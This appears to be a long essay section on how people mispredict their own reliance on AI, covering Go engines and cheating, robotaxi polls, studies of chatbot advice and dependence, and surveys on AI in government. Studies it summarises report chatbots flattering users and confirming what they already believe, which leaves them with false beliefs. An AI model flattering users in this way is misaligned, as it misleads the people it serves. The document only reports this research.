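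That undermines the second and third tests, since a player can still be playing from memory when the position is new or the opponent has departed from the engine's line. Her objection to the first test is that an opening position usually offers more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and professionals know those from engine study too, so a move that isn't the engine's first choice can still come from the engine.

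She doesn't address the two tests on novelty, but her argument extends to them fairly easily. Suppose that players know 20 good patterns for each of the four corners. These combine into 160,000 boards, before counting the order in which the corners fill. At sixty moves a game, 600,000 engine moves amount to only 10,000 openings. Players could combine memorised patterns in new ways for years without repeating many of them, and the index would show a sharp rise in originality.

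Her reading of the opening, then, seems the better one. Her further claim, that professionals have not improved where it matters, is less secure, partly because of a problem she herself raises with the index. The same loss in points can change the win rate by very different amounts. On an empty board, her computer gives White a 60% chance with 7.5 points of compensation and 44% with 6.5, a difference of 16 percentage points for a single point. In a lopsided game, a point may make almost no difference. She considers the index fair for comparing moves at the same stage of the game, but that holds only if the games are equally close in both periods. If both players have learned from engines to open well, more games should be nearly level at move 60, and mistakes after that will count for more on the index. Middle-game scores could then stay flat even if middle-game play improved. A better test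 would measure the loss in points of territory, which KataGo can also estimate.

Her readers suggested why engine study might fail to carry over. One compared it with mathematics, where checking a proof is far easier than constructing one. The engine gives the answer without a proof, so a player can see that a move is right and still be no better at finding the next one alone.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

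In July 2026, the Korea Baduk Association marked the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match with three games between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo. Shin started each game with two extra stones, which gave him a lead of about 18 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

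Shin lost the first game. KataGo made an early move he had never seen, and he told his Seoul interviewer that he then lost far too easily. In the second game, he steered into a very long joseki that professionals know from the AlphaGo era. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that 53 moves settled about a quarter of the board in about five minutes, which left the engine less room for complications. He had promised to avoid fighting, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, but at move 102 he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and won the battle that followed. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

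Expectations for Shin Jin-seo had been low. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says that many experts would have called a single win a success, and that some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones. In practice, Shin had never won with two stones, even against weaker versions of KataGo with less time. The experts underrated him, much as Lee had underrated AlphaGo.

The commentator Park Jung-sang thinks the match shows that people have learned from engines. Without ten years of training with AI, he said, even three stones would have been difficult. That is plausible, but nobody can test it, because no professional of 2015 ever faced KataGo. The closest comparison is Lee, though he has been retired for years. According to Kim, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee has lost to an engine with two stones and barely beaten one when he had unlimited time and it had 20 seconds a move.

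The second game supports both sides of the argument. Shin Jin-seo recited more than fifty moves, as Vazquez Nuñez would expect, and then won a middle-game fight that nobody could have memorised. His defeat in the first game, after an unfamiliar move, fits her view better. Three games against an engine he had spent months studying are too few to settle the argument. He also noticed that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind, and exploiting that is a skill specific to this opponent.

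He began each game about 18.5 points ahead. KataGo outplayed him even in the two games he won, gaining 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. He said he couldn't be confident of beating it regularly with the same handicap.

### Engines in a league without prizes

Professionals have strong reasons to study with engines, but rules forbid them from consulting engines during play. Amateurs playing for fun are a more revealing case, because no money is at stake and people play practice games to improve.

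Vazquez Nuñez began teaching at an online Go school in 2020. Its league had no ratings or prizes, and the teachers did not expect anyone to cheat. Soon some students were playing better games than the teachers could. In a few games both sides played an engine's top moves throughout. She now estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. When a friend asked her to look at a promising child's games in a youth league, she concluded that nearly all the children were regularly using engines against one another.

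Over the years she interviewed many of the students, including some who had not come forward on their own. Few had set out to deceive anyone. A student would start a normal game, get stuck on an annoying move, and glance at a second screen where the engine was already running, the way people peek at the answer to a puzzle. Others didn't want to look incompetent to the rest of the school, and some of them played only moves that lost no more than a certain number of points by the engine's count.

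She was shocked that every student she heard from insisted they had kept artistic control. They felt that they were still thinking and improving, and that the engine was a tool that brought out what was already in them. She writes on her blog, as tuesdaybornwhale, about an acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server and explained to her in detail how studying with AI had improved him. She looked up his games and concluded that he had used an engine in every one. She thinks people who consult a much stronger player mid-game soon start taking its first choice every time, because their own idea looks worse once they have seen the stronger player's.

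The students' sense of control may have been partly accurate, since someone who checks one move in a hundred still chooses the other 99. But a player who takes the engine's first choice whenever the position gets difficult is left to choose only the moves that matter little. His control is limited in much the same way as that of the admissions officer who may adjust every forecast by five points.

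The rates depend on her judgement. She inferred engine use from the quality of the moves and from confessions, and had no log of what ran on anyone's computer. A weak amateur who suddenly plays a whole game at superhuman level is easy to spot, but checking an engine once in a long game is nearly impossible to detect, so she could have missed many of the occasional users. She could also have mistaken some well-memorised openings for cheating. The school is also not a representative sample of Go players in general.

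During the pandemic, the organisers of the more prestigious online tournaments required players to sit in front of a camera. A determined cheat could easily have got round this, but she thinks it stopped almost all engine use, which threats and fair-play committees had failed to do. The comparison is imperfect because the players in those tournaments also had more reputation to lose, and anyone who evaded the camera would have hidden their cheating more carefully. Still, her conclusion fits what the students told her. People who peek out of idle curiosity will stop if peeking takes planning, because they would then have to think of themselves as cheats.

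Enforcement in online Go was otherwise weak. In 2018 officials of a European team championship banned a player for suspected engine use, but an appeal overturned the ban. Vazquez Nuñez believes the affair taught organisers that accusing anyone would cause trouble and probably achieve nothing. By contrast, she writes in the discussion under her essay, the big chess websites run automatic detection and punish players based on the results, which she thinks reduces engine use considerably. Another commenter recalled many bans among strong chess players just below the top level, so chess has hardly solved the problem. But the games are similar and the engines equally tempting, so if Vazquez Nuñez is right, how much people hand over depends heavily on what the rules make easy. A forecast that ignores cameras or detection software will then be wrong, even if the forecaster knows herself well.

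Vazquez Nuñez draws a much wider conclusion, that we as a species consistently "underestimate our own willingness" to give up culture, economy and autonomy to AI, even without a financial motive. She offers this as an intuition about gradual disempowerment and says her essay uses anecdotes to convey a mood and isn't a rigorous case.

The essay's anecdotes show only people misdescribing their present use of engines, which is the first of the office manager's possible mistakes. They don't show the second, because nobody asked the students when they joined the league whether they would use an engine, so there is no prediction to compare with what they did. Some might have said yes. Even the first mistake is uncertain in some cases, since players despise engine cheats and a student who talks of artistic control may be saving face rather than mistaken.

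The teachers did get a forecast wrong. They expected little or no engine use in a league where students had nothing to win by it, but by Vazquez Nuñez's estimate half the students used one. The teachers underestimated how readily other people turn to a machine, as the researchers did with Logg's dating experiment. The teachers' error is weaker evidence because they didn't write their expectation down, and Vazquez Nuñez recalls it after years of thinking about the subject.

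Her argument about skill is stronger. She compares engine users to mathematics students who think they understand the subject because they can follow each line of a proof, until an exam includes a problem they haven't rehearsed. She claims that people underestimate how lost they will be once the answer is no longer in front of them, and a few of the software engineers who replied to her saw the same thing in their own work. People could predict exactly how much they will use an engine and still be wrong about how it will affect their play.

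Several readers objected that none of this is new, because Go players have always copied stronger players. When a master wins with a new opening, others take it up without understanding it. Amateurs also look up joseki in online collections. One reader recalled a precedent for the cheating too: weak players on older servers would suddenly play like strong ones, perhaps because a friend had taken over.

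The objection is fair for openings but weaker for the league. Professionals who copy the blue spots are doing what their teachers did with the games of famous players, except that a student could ask a master why he had played a move and argue with the answer. But no student could have a champion beside him in every practice game, free of charge and willing to help with any move the student found tiresome. A student who copied a master's opening also had to play the rest of the game himself, while the students who used an engine throughout gave up the practice they had joined the league to get.

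## Driverless cars, personal advice and companionship, 2017 to 2026

Nobody asked the students in the Go league beforehand whether they would use an engine, but pollsters asked Americans whether they would ride in a driverless car years before most of them had the chance.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars every year. *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2017) reports that three-quarters of drivers were afraid to ride in one and 19% would trust one. A year later, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) cites AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers had become willing to ride. Fear later rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I Magazine,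 2025) gives the next two annual figures, and Kelley Blue Book reports the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car in recent years.

Over the same period Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, grew quickly. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) and *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs) give the company's own counts.

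| Year | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 75% | 19% | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 50,000 (May) |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 250,000 (April) |
| 2026 | – | – | 500,000 (March) |

The small recovery in trust in 2025, from 9% to 13%, may not be real. AAA surveyed 888 adults that year, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, and a rise of that size between two such surveys is close to what chance could produce. There is better evidence for the longer decline. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and with driverless cars of their own, but more comfortable with driverless trains.

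People who had always said they would ride in a driverless car could have taken all of Waymo's rides, so the table doesn't establish a large gap between what people predicted and what they did. Even if a different person took each of the 500,000 weekly rides, there would be only half a million riders, while AAA reported a gain of 20 million willing drivers in 2018 alone. Waymo is also still small compared with Uber. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* notes that Uber provides more than a million rides an hour, which means it takes Uber less than half an hour to provide as many rides as Waymo does in a week.

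Much of the growth came from new cities, where people who were already willing got their first chance to ride. California's figures show that other factors can also change ridership considerably. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier. In July and August the weekly figure was about 9% below June's, a dip that coincided with Waymo's pause of more than two months in using freeways. September's figure was about 24% above the July and August average. Californians' trust in machines can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so a ridership forecast based on attitudes would have missed both the fall and the recovery.

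### People who share the road

People who tell AAA they will never ride in a driverless car can stick to that, but they can't choose whether to meet one at a crossing. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, and 47.9% of those miles, about 16 million, were on public streets with no passenger aboard. Waymo reported 201 collisions for the quarter, including any contact, however minor, down from 291 the quarter before.

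Residents' complaints differ from riders' worries. Liberal.gr reports that San Francisco is concerned about stalled cars, which police officers or firefighters sometimes have to deal with, and that two federal bodies are investigating how robotaxis behave around school buses. In August 2026 the state regulator approved an expansion by Waymo covering 18 counties. The regulator and the company made that decision, so the cars' arrival is not evidence that residents there misjudged what they would accept.

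People who live among driverless cars may come to like them. An AAA spokesman suggested this in CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey*, and his colleague Matthew Conde told AAA Oregon/Idaho that his first ride, in Arizona, was exciting at first and then felt ordinary. Higher trust in cities with these cars might come from daily contact, but Waymo may also have started in places where people already liked new technology.

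### Forecasts that ran ahead of the cars

Americans' forecasts for their country were much bolder than their plans for themselves. In AAA's 2019 survey, 55% believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, but only 19% would have been comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car (Insurance Journal, 2019). The forecast will almost certainly prove wrong, although 2029 is still three years away. Kelley Blue Book pointed out in 2025 that no true self-driving car was on sale in the United States. The average car on American roads is more than ten years old, so even if every new car sold from now on could drive itself, most cars on the road in 2029 could not.

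So the public overestimated how fast driverless cars would develop, unlike Lee Sedol and the Go specialists, who underestimated the progress of Go programs. Some respondents may also have been thinking of driver-assistance systems rather than driverless cars. AAA found in 2023 that 22% of Americans expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, and someone who believes that could think self-driving cars are already common.

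Companies also make forecasts, and they have more information and more reason to be optimistic. Waymo's co-chief executive set out a path in February 2026 from about 400,000 rides a week to a million within the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). California supplied roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring. If that share had held, California's 357,000 weekly rides in September would imply about 540,000 nationally, far short of the target. But the share may well have fallen, since Waymo had reached 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Waymo doesn't publish its fleet sizes, which would help in estimating the share.

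### Who would let a chatbot advise, draft or act

Chatbots are available everywhere and cost little or nothing to try, so people who resolve not to use them face more temptation than people who resolve not to ride in robotaxis. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain how far they would involve a chatbot in their personal lives. The participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then read how three AI advisers, matched to those values in different ways, answered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work.

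Participants then considered new tasks, including apologising to someone, answering a hostile public comment and screening job candidates. For each task, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft their replies to friends who had asked for advice, knowing they could edit the drafts before sending them. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting.

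The rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people distinguish between advice and delegation, because both conditions used the same six tasks. The drafting tasks were different, so the middle figure is less comparable. Refusals depended little on whom the task affected. Participants refused to let an adviser act in 37% of choices about their own relationships and reputation, and in 40% of choices about job candidates, charities and online posts.

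Still, in 62% of choices people were willing to let a chatbot act for them in matters that many would call personal or moral. That is high for a stated preference, and it leaves limited room for a positive prediction gap. The figure may be inflated, because participants chose between "None of them" and three advisers they had just spent time comparing, and their choice had no consequences. People whose questionnaires showed the clearest priorities refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest.

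When participants chose an adviser for a dilemma, they most often picked the one that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that shared their values and recommended what those values favoured. When asked in the abstract, people seem to want an adviser who will challenge them.

### What people did with the advice

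*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people acted on a chatbot's advice. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Each participant spent 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied the model's instructions between these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

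Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are less striking because 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed suggestions, from a chat that wasn't meant to give advice. This suggests that much of the advice was easy to follow, or that participants overstated what they had done, since the study relied entirely on self-reports.

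Luettgau and colleagues were more worried that people did not seem to adjust their reliance on the advice to the risk. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no reliable difference from low-stakes advice. An automated grader rated the stakes by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice.

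That conclusion goes too far unless the advice was bad. Someone with a serious problem ought to follow sound advice, and the researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful and blocked those before anyone saw them. A chatbot was not necessarily a poor choice of adviser, either. *When AI Gives Advice* found that experts ranked chatbots' answers above the most popular human answers on Reddit. The experts also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on nearly every measure, so a newer model isn't always a better adviser. The trial therefore shows a great deal of deference but little over-reliance. It also shows little benefit, since a few weeks later people who had discussed their problems were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies.

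The paper also reports no sign of algorithm aversion, but the trial had no human advisers, so it could not have detected any. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human advisers. Participants decided how much real money to donate after a discussion with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations were still about the same in all three groups.

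Anyone forecasting from those ratings would have predicted too much influence. Changes by individual donors may have cancelled each other out, but donors who called the conversation "convincing" were evidently judging its quality, not reporting that it had convinced them. People can also be selective about moral advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

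### Handing over judgement in private

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use rather than experiments, in which participants know that researchers are watching. It covered 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

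They looked for signs that a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the AI's, or lead her to hand the AI decisions and actions that ought to express her values. Because they could not see anyone's real values, they rated the potential for each of these three dangers on a four-step scale from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by topic. Some moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. The 8% is approximate, because the classifier usually came within one step of a human rater on a four-step scale, and one step can separate a mild case, which the 8% excludes, from a moderate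 one, which it includes.

In one recurring pattern, users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the texts almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. Few people would list courtship among the tasks they intend to hand to a machine, but these users asked for the scripts and were not tricked into using them.

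In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, but they allow that it may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The ratings are hard to reconcile with the taste for challenge in Park's study, because chatbots in Sharma's study most often led users to false beliefs by flattering them and confirming what they already thought. The two studies involved different people and tasks, but people may well want a different adviser in the middle of a quarrel than they would choose when calm.

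About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as later regret over a message the AI had drafted. The true number must be higher, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. These users had misjudged how they would feel about delegating, which is a different error from misjudging whether they would delegate.

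The one trace of the second error comes from a group of conversations that showed severe dependence. Users asked the chatbot about almost everything, down to whether to shower or eat first. Some kept returning after saying that they meant to act on their own, a failed self-prediction like the kind Altman described, but from people in much worse circumstances. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and people in such distress are a poor guide to everyone else.

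### Companionship

The first few conversations with an AI companion can give people the wrong idea of what will follow. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is a month-long trial of chatbots that researchers tuned either to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel better in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this effect shrank with repeated use, and the chatbots did not improve people's emotional or social health.

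People at first found emotional conversations more appealing than political ones, but over the month, the people who talked about politics were the ones whose emotional health improved slightly, though the researchers had not assigned the topics at random. A user who bases her forecast on a pleasant first evening will therefore expect too much, as projection bias would lead her to do. It is unclear whether she will then use the companion less than she forecast, because people often keep habits that no longer make them happy.

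Trials like this can measure how companionship affects people but not how many would choose it. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) has the same limitation. Researchers told one group to use an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day, sent reminders, and spot-checked a fifth of the accounts. They asked participants whether they had come to rely on AI for important decisions or to spend less time with friends and family. Any reliance that developed would have begun with an instruction and had little to do with participants' earlier intentions.

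### Why an answer changes

Someone may start using a machine she once refused because it improved, she got used to it, or she saw other people use it. She may also have been wrong from the start about what she would accept. The AAA averages can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether any individual changed her answer. They do count against the idea that better technology increases trust by itself, since trust was lower in 2025 than in 2017, even though driverless cars were operating as a taxi service by then.

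Sharma and colleagues have a similar difficulty explaining their trend. In the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have grown more trusting, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

The British trial comes closest to isolating self-prediction. Participants said straight after talking to the chatbot whether they intended to follow its advice, and reported weeks later whether they had. Both answers concerned the same advice from the same model, so an improvement in the technology can't explain a mismatch. Participants' intentions strongly predicted whether they reported following the advice, but they had already heard it when they stated those intentions. Predicting before the conversation whether they would take a machine's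 advice on their health or their marriage would have been a much harder test of self-knowledge.

None of these studies isolates the influence of other people's example. Waymo's city-by-city launches would allow a test. Researchers could interview residents before the cars arrive, describe the cars' safety record, and ask who would ride. They could then offer free rides to a random half of those who said no. If only that half became more willing to ride, experience would be the likely cause. If both halves became more willing as robotaxis spread, other people's example would be a more likely cause, though news coverage could have the same effect. If many of them accepted the first ride they were offered, in a car no better than the one described, the most likely explanation would be that they had predicted their own behavior poorly.

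## Government and public decisions, 2019 to 2026

Citizens cannot opt out of their government's use of AI. When a tax office adopts an AI program, the choice applies to every taxpayer. Polls record what citizens say they would accept, but ministers and officials decide what to delegate. If their decisions differ from the poll answers, that does not necessarily mean anyone mispredicted their own behavior.

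### Replacing members of parliament

*European Tech Insights 2019*, a survey by IE University in Spain, asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". It reported that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. The figures for individual countries average 29%, so the university must have calculated the overall figure differently. The 25% may be a share of all respondents, including those who gave no answer, who made up 14% on another question. A similar share here would bring 29% down to about 25%.

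IE University's press release *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported a comparison that respondents had not made, because the question they were asked didn't mention politicians.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. Respondents were asked whether they favoured "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country and giving those seats" to an algorithm with access to respondents' data "to maximise your interests". The headline figure of 51% support in Europe combines the 16% who were strongly in favour and the 35% who were somewhat in favour. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. Among Europeans, it was above 60% for those aged 25 to 34, while most of those over 55 were against.

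The IE University question combines two proposals: cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to an algorithm. The first is popular on its own. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters approved a cut in their parliament from 945 elected members to 600. An Italian who wanted fewer politicians could easily have answered yes without caring much how the empty seats were filled. The wording also assumes that the algorithm would work for the respondent, which people doubt their representatives do.

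The researchers also asked people whether they would prefer a human or an AI to decide their welfare payments. The table compares the answers from the six large or medium-sized countries that took part in both years.

| Country | AI makes important national decisions (2019) | AI gets some seats in parliament (2021) | AI decides your welfare payments (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 41% |
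| Italy | 28% | 59% | 37% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 24% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 22% |

In each of these countries, more people would give an algorithm seats in parliament than would let one decide their own welfare payments. Many may have been using the question about seats to complain about politicians. If they wanted AI to govern them, the result would be odd, because parliament makes the rules for welfare and much else. The two questions had different formats, which may explain part of the difference, but the welfare question opened with the claim that AI is often more accurate than humans, which should have raised support for AI.

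The change over time also suggests that politics affected support. Britons and Spaniards had heard about much the same technology, but support stayed at 31% in Britain and rose by 40 points in Spain. With roughly 250 respondents per country in 2021, chance could explain a change of several points but not 40. The different wording probably mattered more in countries where people were angrier with their parliaments.

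The researchers shared this view of their results. Diego Rubio, who ran the university's Center for the Governance of Change in 2019, linked the answers to mistrust of governments and politicians. Oscar Jonsson, his successor on the 2021 survey, pointed to a long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Europeans in the 2021 survey ranked ending corruption first among ways to improve their belief in democracy. But the published results don't show whether the people who distrusted politicians most were also the ones who favoured the algorithm, which would test the researchers' explanation directly.

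### Trusting a chatbot more than a representative

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the Global Dialogues, an international series of surveys in which participants answer questions and vote on one another's statements. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* claims that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

The figure seems to come from two separate ratings. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of about 1,050 participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trusted a chatbot but not officials could therefore be anything from 30% to 58%, depending on how many trusted both. The 58% may also be too high, since the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports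 50% trust in chatbots across three rounds in 2025.

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) concedes that comparing chatbots with politicians is a bit "apples-to-oranges", because chatbots, unlike most politicians, are always available and often flatter their users. Politicians also have to serve people who disagree with one another, while a chatbot can tell each person that they are right.

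Project Liberty concludes that people are shifting their trust from institutions to digital companions, but there is better evidence that politicians were already unpopular. *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (OECD, 2026) reports that 37% of people across OECD countries have high or moderately high trust in their parliament. The average stayed fairly stable between 2021 and 2025, as chatbots became common. The OECD also found that 40% believe elected officials "do not care about people like me".

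University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged human decision-makers more harshly after thinking about decisions made by AI. If a survey has half an hour of questions about chatbots before its questions about elected representatives, the chatbot questions alone could lower the representatives' ratings.

For the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. The results distinguish believing that AI could make better decisions from wanting it to decide, two opinions that earlier headlines conflated. While 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them when asked how they would most like their community's decisions to be made. About half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps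 them understand the issues while they decide. Even if AI decided more accurately than people, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

So people who thought an AI would decide better outnumbered those who wanted one to decide by about ten to one. This is more striking because the participants should, if anything, have been keener on AI than the general public. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and the organisers describe them as digitally engaged.

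The 3.7% is a poor forecast of what people will tolerate, though. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, but most people in democracies live with that arrangement and seldom attend public meetings. Nearly half the participants said that one thing keeping them from having a say is that their view won't change anything. People who want to decide everything themselves but expect their view to change nothing may not resist much when someone else decides.

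The popular option also lets people defer to the AI. A resident who reads only the AI's summary of a planning dispute may cast her own vote but take her opinion from the summary. In the same survey, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with it representing them, though only 9.5% would send an AI to a meeting in their place.

In a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 election, the AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research political issues. In the Netherlands, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents thought they were unlikely to ask an AI for advice about candidates, parties or election issues. The British figures don't test the Dutch predictions, because the countries differ and looking up an issue is a smaller step than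 asking for voting advice.

### Advice, efficiency and lost control

Haesevoets and colleagues, in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), report three experimental studies with British respondents. Respondents didn't want to exclude AI from public decisions altogether, but they wanted it to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and they preferred it to advise those people rather than decide alone. They thought it less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found a similar preference in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies. People tended to support AI that adds to human ability and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement.

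Haesevoets and colleagues also asked about three sources of a decision's legitimacy, which are who has a say in it, how the process is run, and how good the result is. Respondents thought AI added less legitimacy than people did and that, like human experts, it did so mainly through the quality of the result. They seem to have thought of AI as a technical adviser that could improve a policy but had no right to choose it.

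Survey respondents can easily say that AI should have a limited share in a decision, but an official may find that limit hard to keep to at work. When she estimates next year's school places, she can move her figure a quarter of the way towards a program's, but she must either grant or refuse a visa. If she always does what the program recommends, its advice fully determines her decisions, whatever share she meant to give it.

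Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined how government use of AI affects people's sense of control. They start from principal-agent theory, which deals with cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) and can't fully supervise the work. A government that uses AI may be unable to assess how the AI reaches its decisions, and may lose the staff and skills needed to take the work back. Citizens may have no effective way to contest the outcome.

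The researchers had 1,198 British adults read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. They randomly assigned which version of each description a participant read. In one version, officials did the work as they do now. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought practical benefits. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of the three risks. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control.

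Describing only the benefits raised trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. When the description added a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. When that risk was dependency, 81.6% of people scored above the midpoint for lost control, compared with 45.4% when officials did the work.

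The descriptions people read also affected how much AI they wanted the state to use. Among those who had read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more. (This is the same figure as for lost control, which may be a coincidence or an error in the paper.) Among those who had read about the benefits of AI, 23% wanted more. Wuttke and colleagues think the AI use described had largely met the demand, but some readers may have liked the idea less once they could picture it. When the description also included a risk, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI.

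The experiment doesn't show how much control people would knowingly give up for a faster tax refund, because nobody offered them that exchange. No version described human officials who had become faster, so the gain in trust may have come from better service and had little to do with AI. The large effect of describing the risks is also less surprising than it seems, because someone who has just read that the government can't take its work back from a machine will naturally agree that "we are losing control".

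The theory behind the experiment, which Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success", is more useful for thinking about prediction. In this theory, early benefits win support, support leads to wider use, and people notice the risks only when the arrangement is hard to reverse. If they are right, citizens could answer every survey honestly and still end up with a government they would have refused at the start. The experiment makes the last step plausible by telling people about the risks now, but it can't show that real governments follow this path.

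### Who decides in practice

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, which went further than anything these surveys had asked about. He promised tenders free of corruption, the complaint that Europeans had ranked first in 2021. Project Liberty cites the appointment as a sign that trust in chatbots is becoming political reality, but it is poor evidence of that because Albanians did not vote on it.

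Rama remained formally in charge, since the president's decree on the new cabinet made him responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked. Who awards contracts in practice depends on how procurement officers use the program. If they approve whatever bid it ranks first, the program and the people who wrote its criteria are making the decision. If the officers choose as before and Diella only announces the winner, Albania has handed over very few decisions.

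Legislators can do the opposite and keep their role while handing the work to AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário had chosen the law's aim and the council had approved it, but the wording came from ChatGPT, and a law's wording determines who has to pay for what. His colleagues could have objected to any clause, but they didn't know they had a reason to read the text differently.

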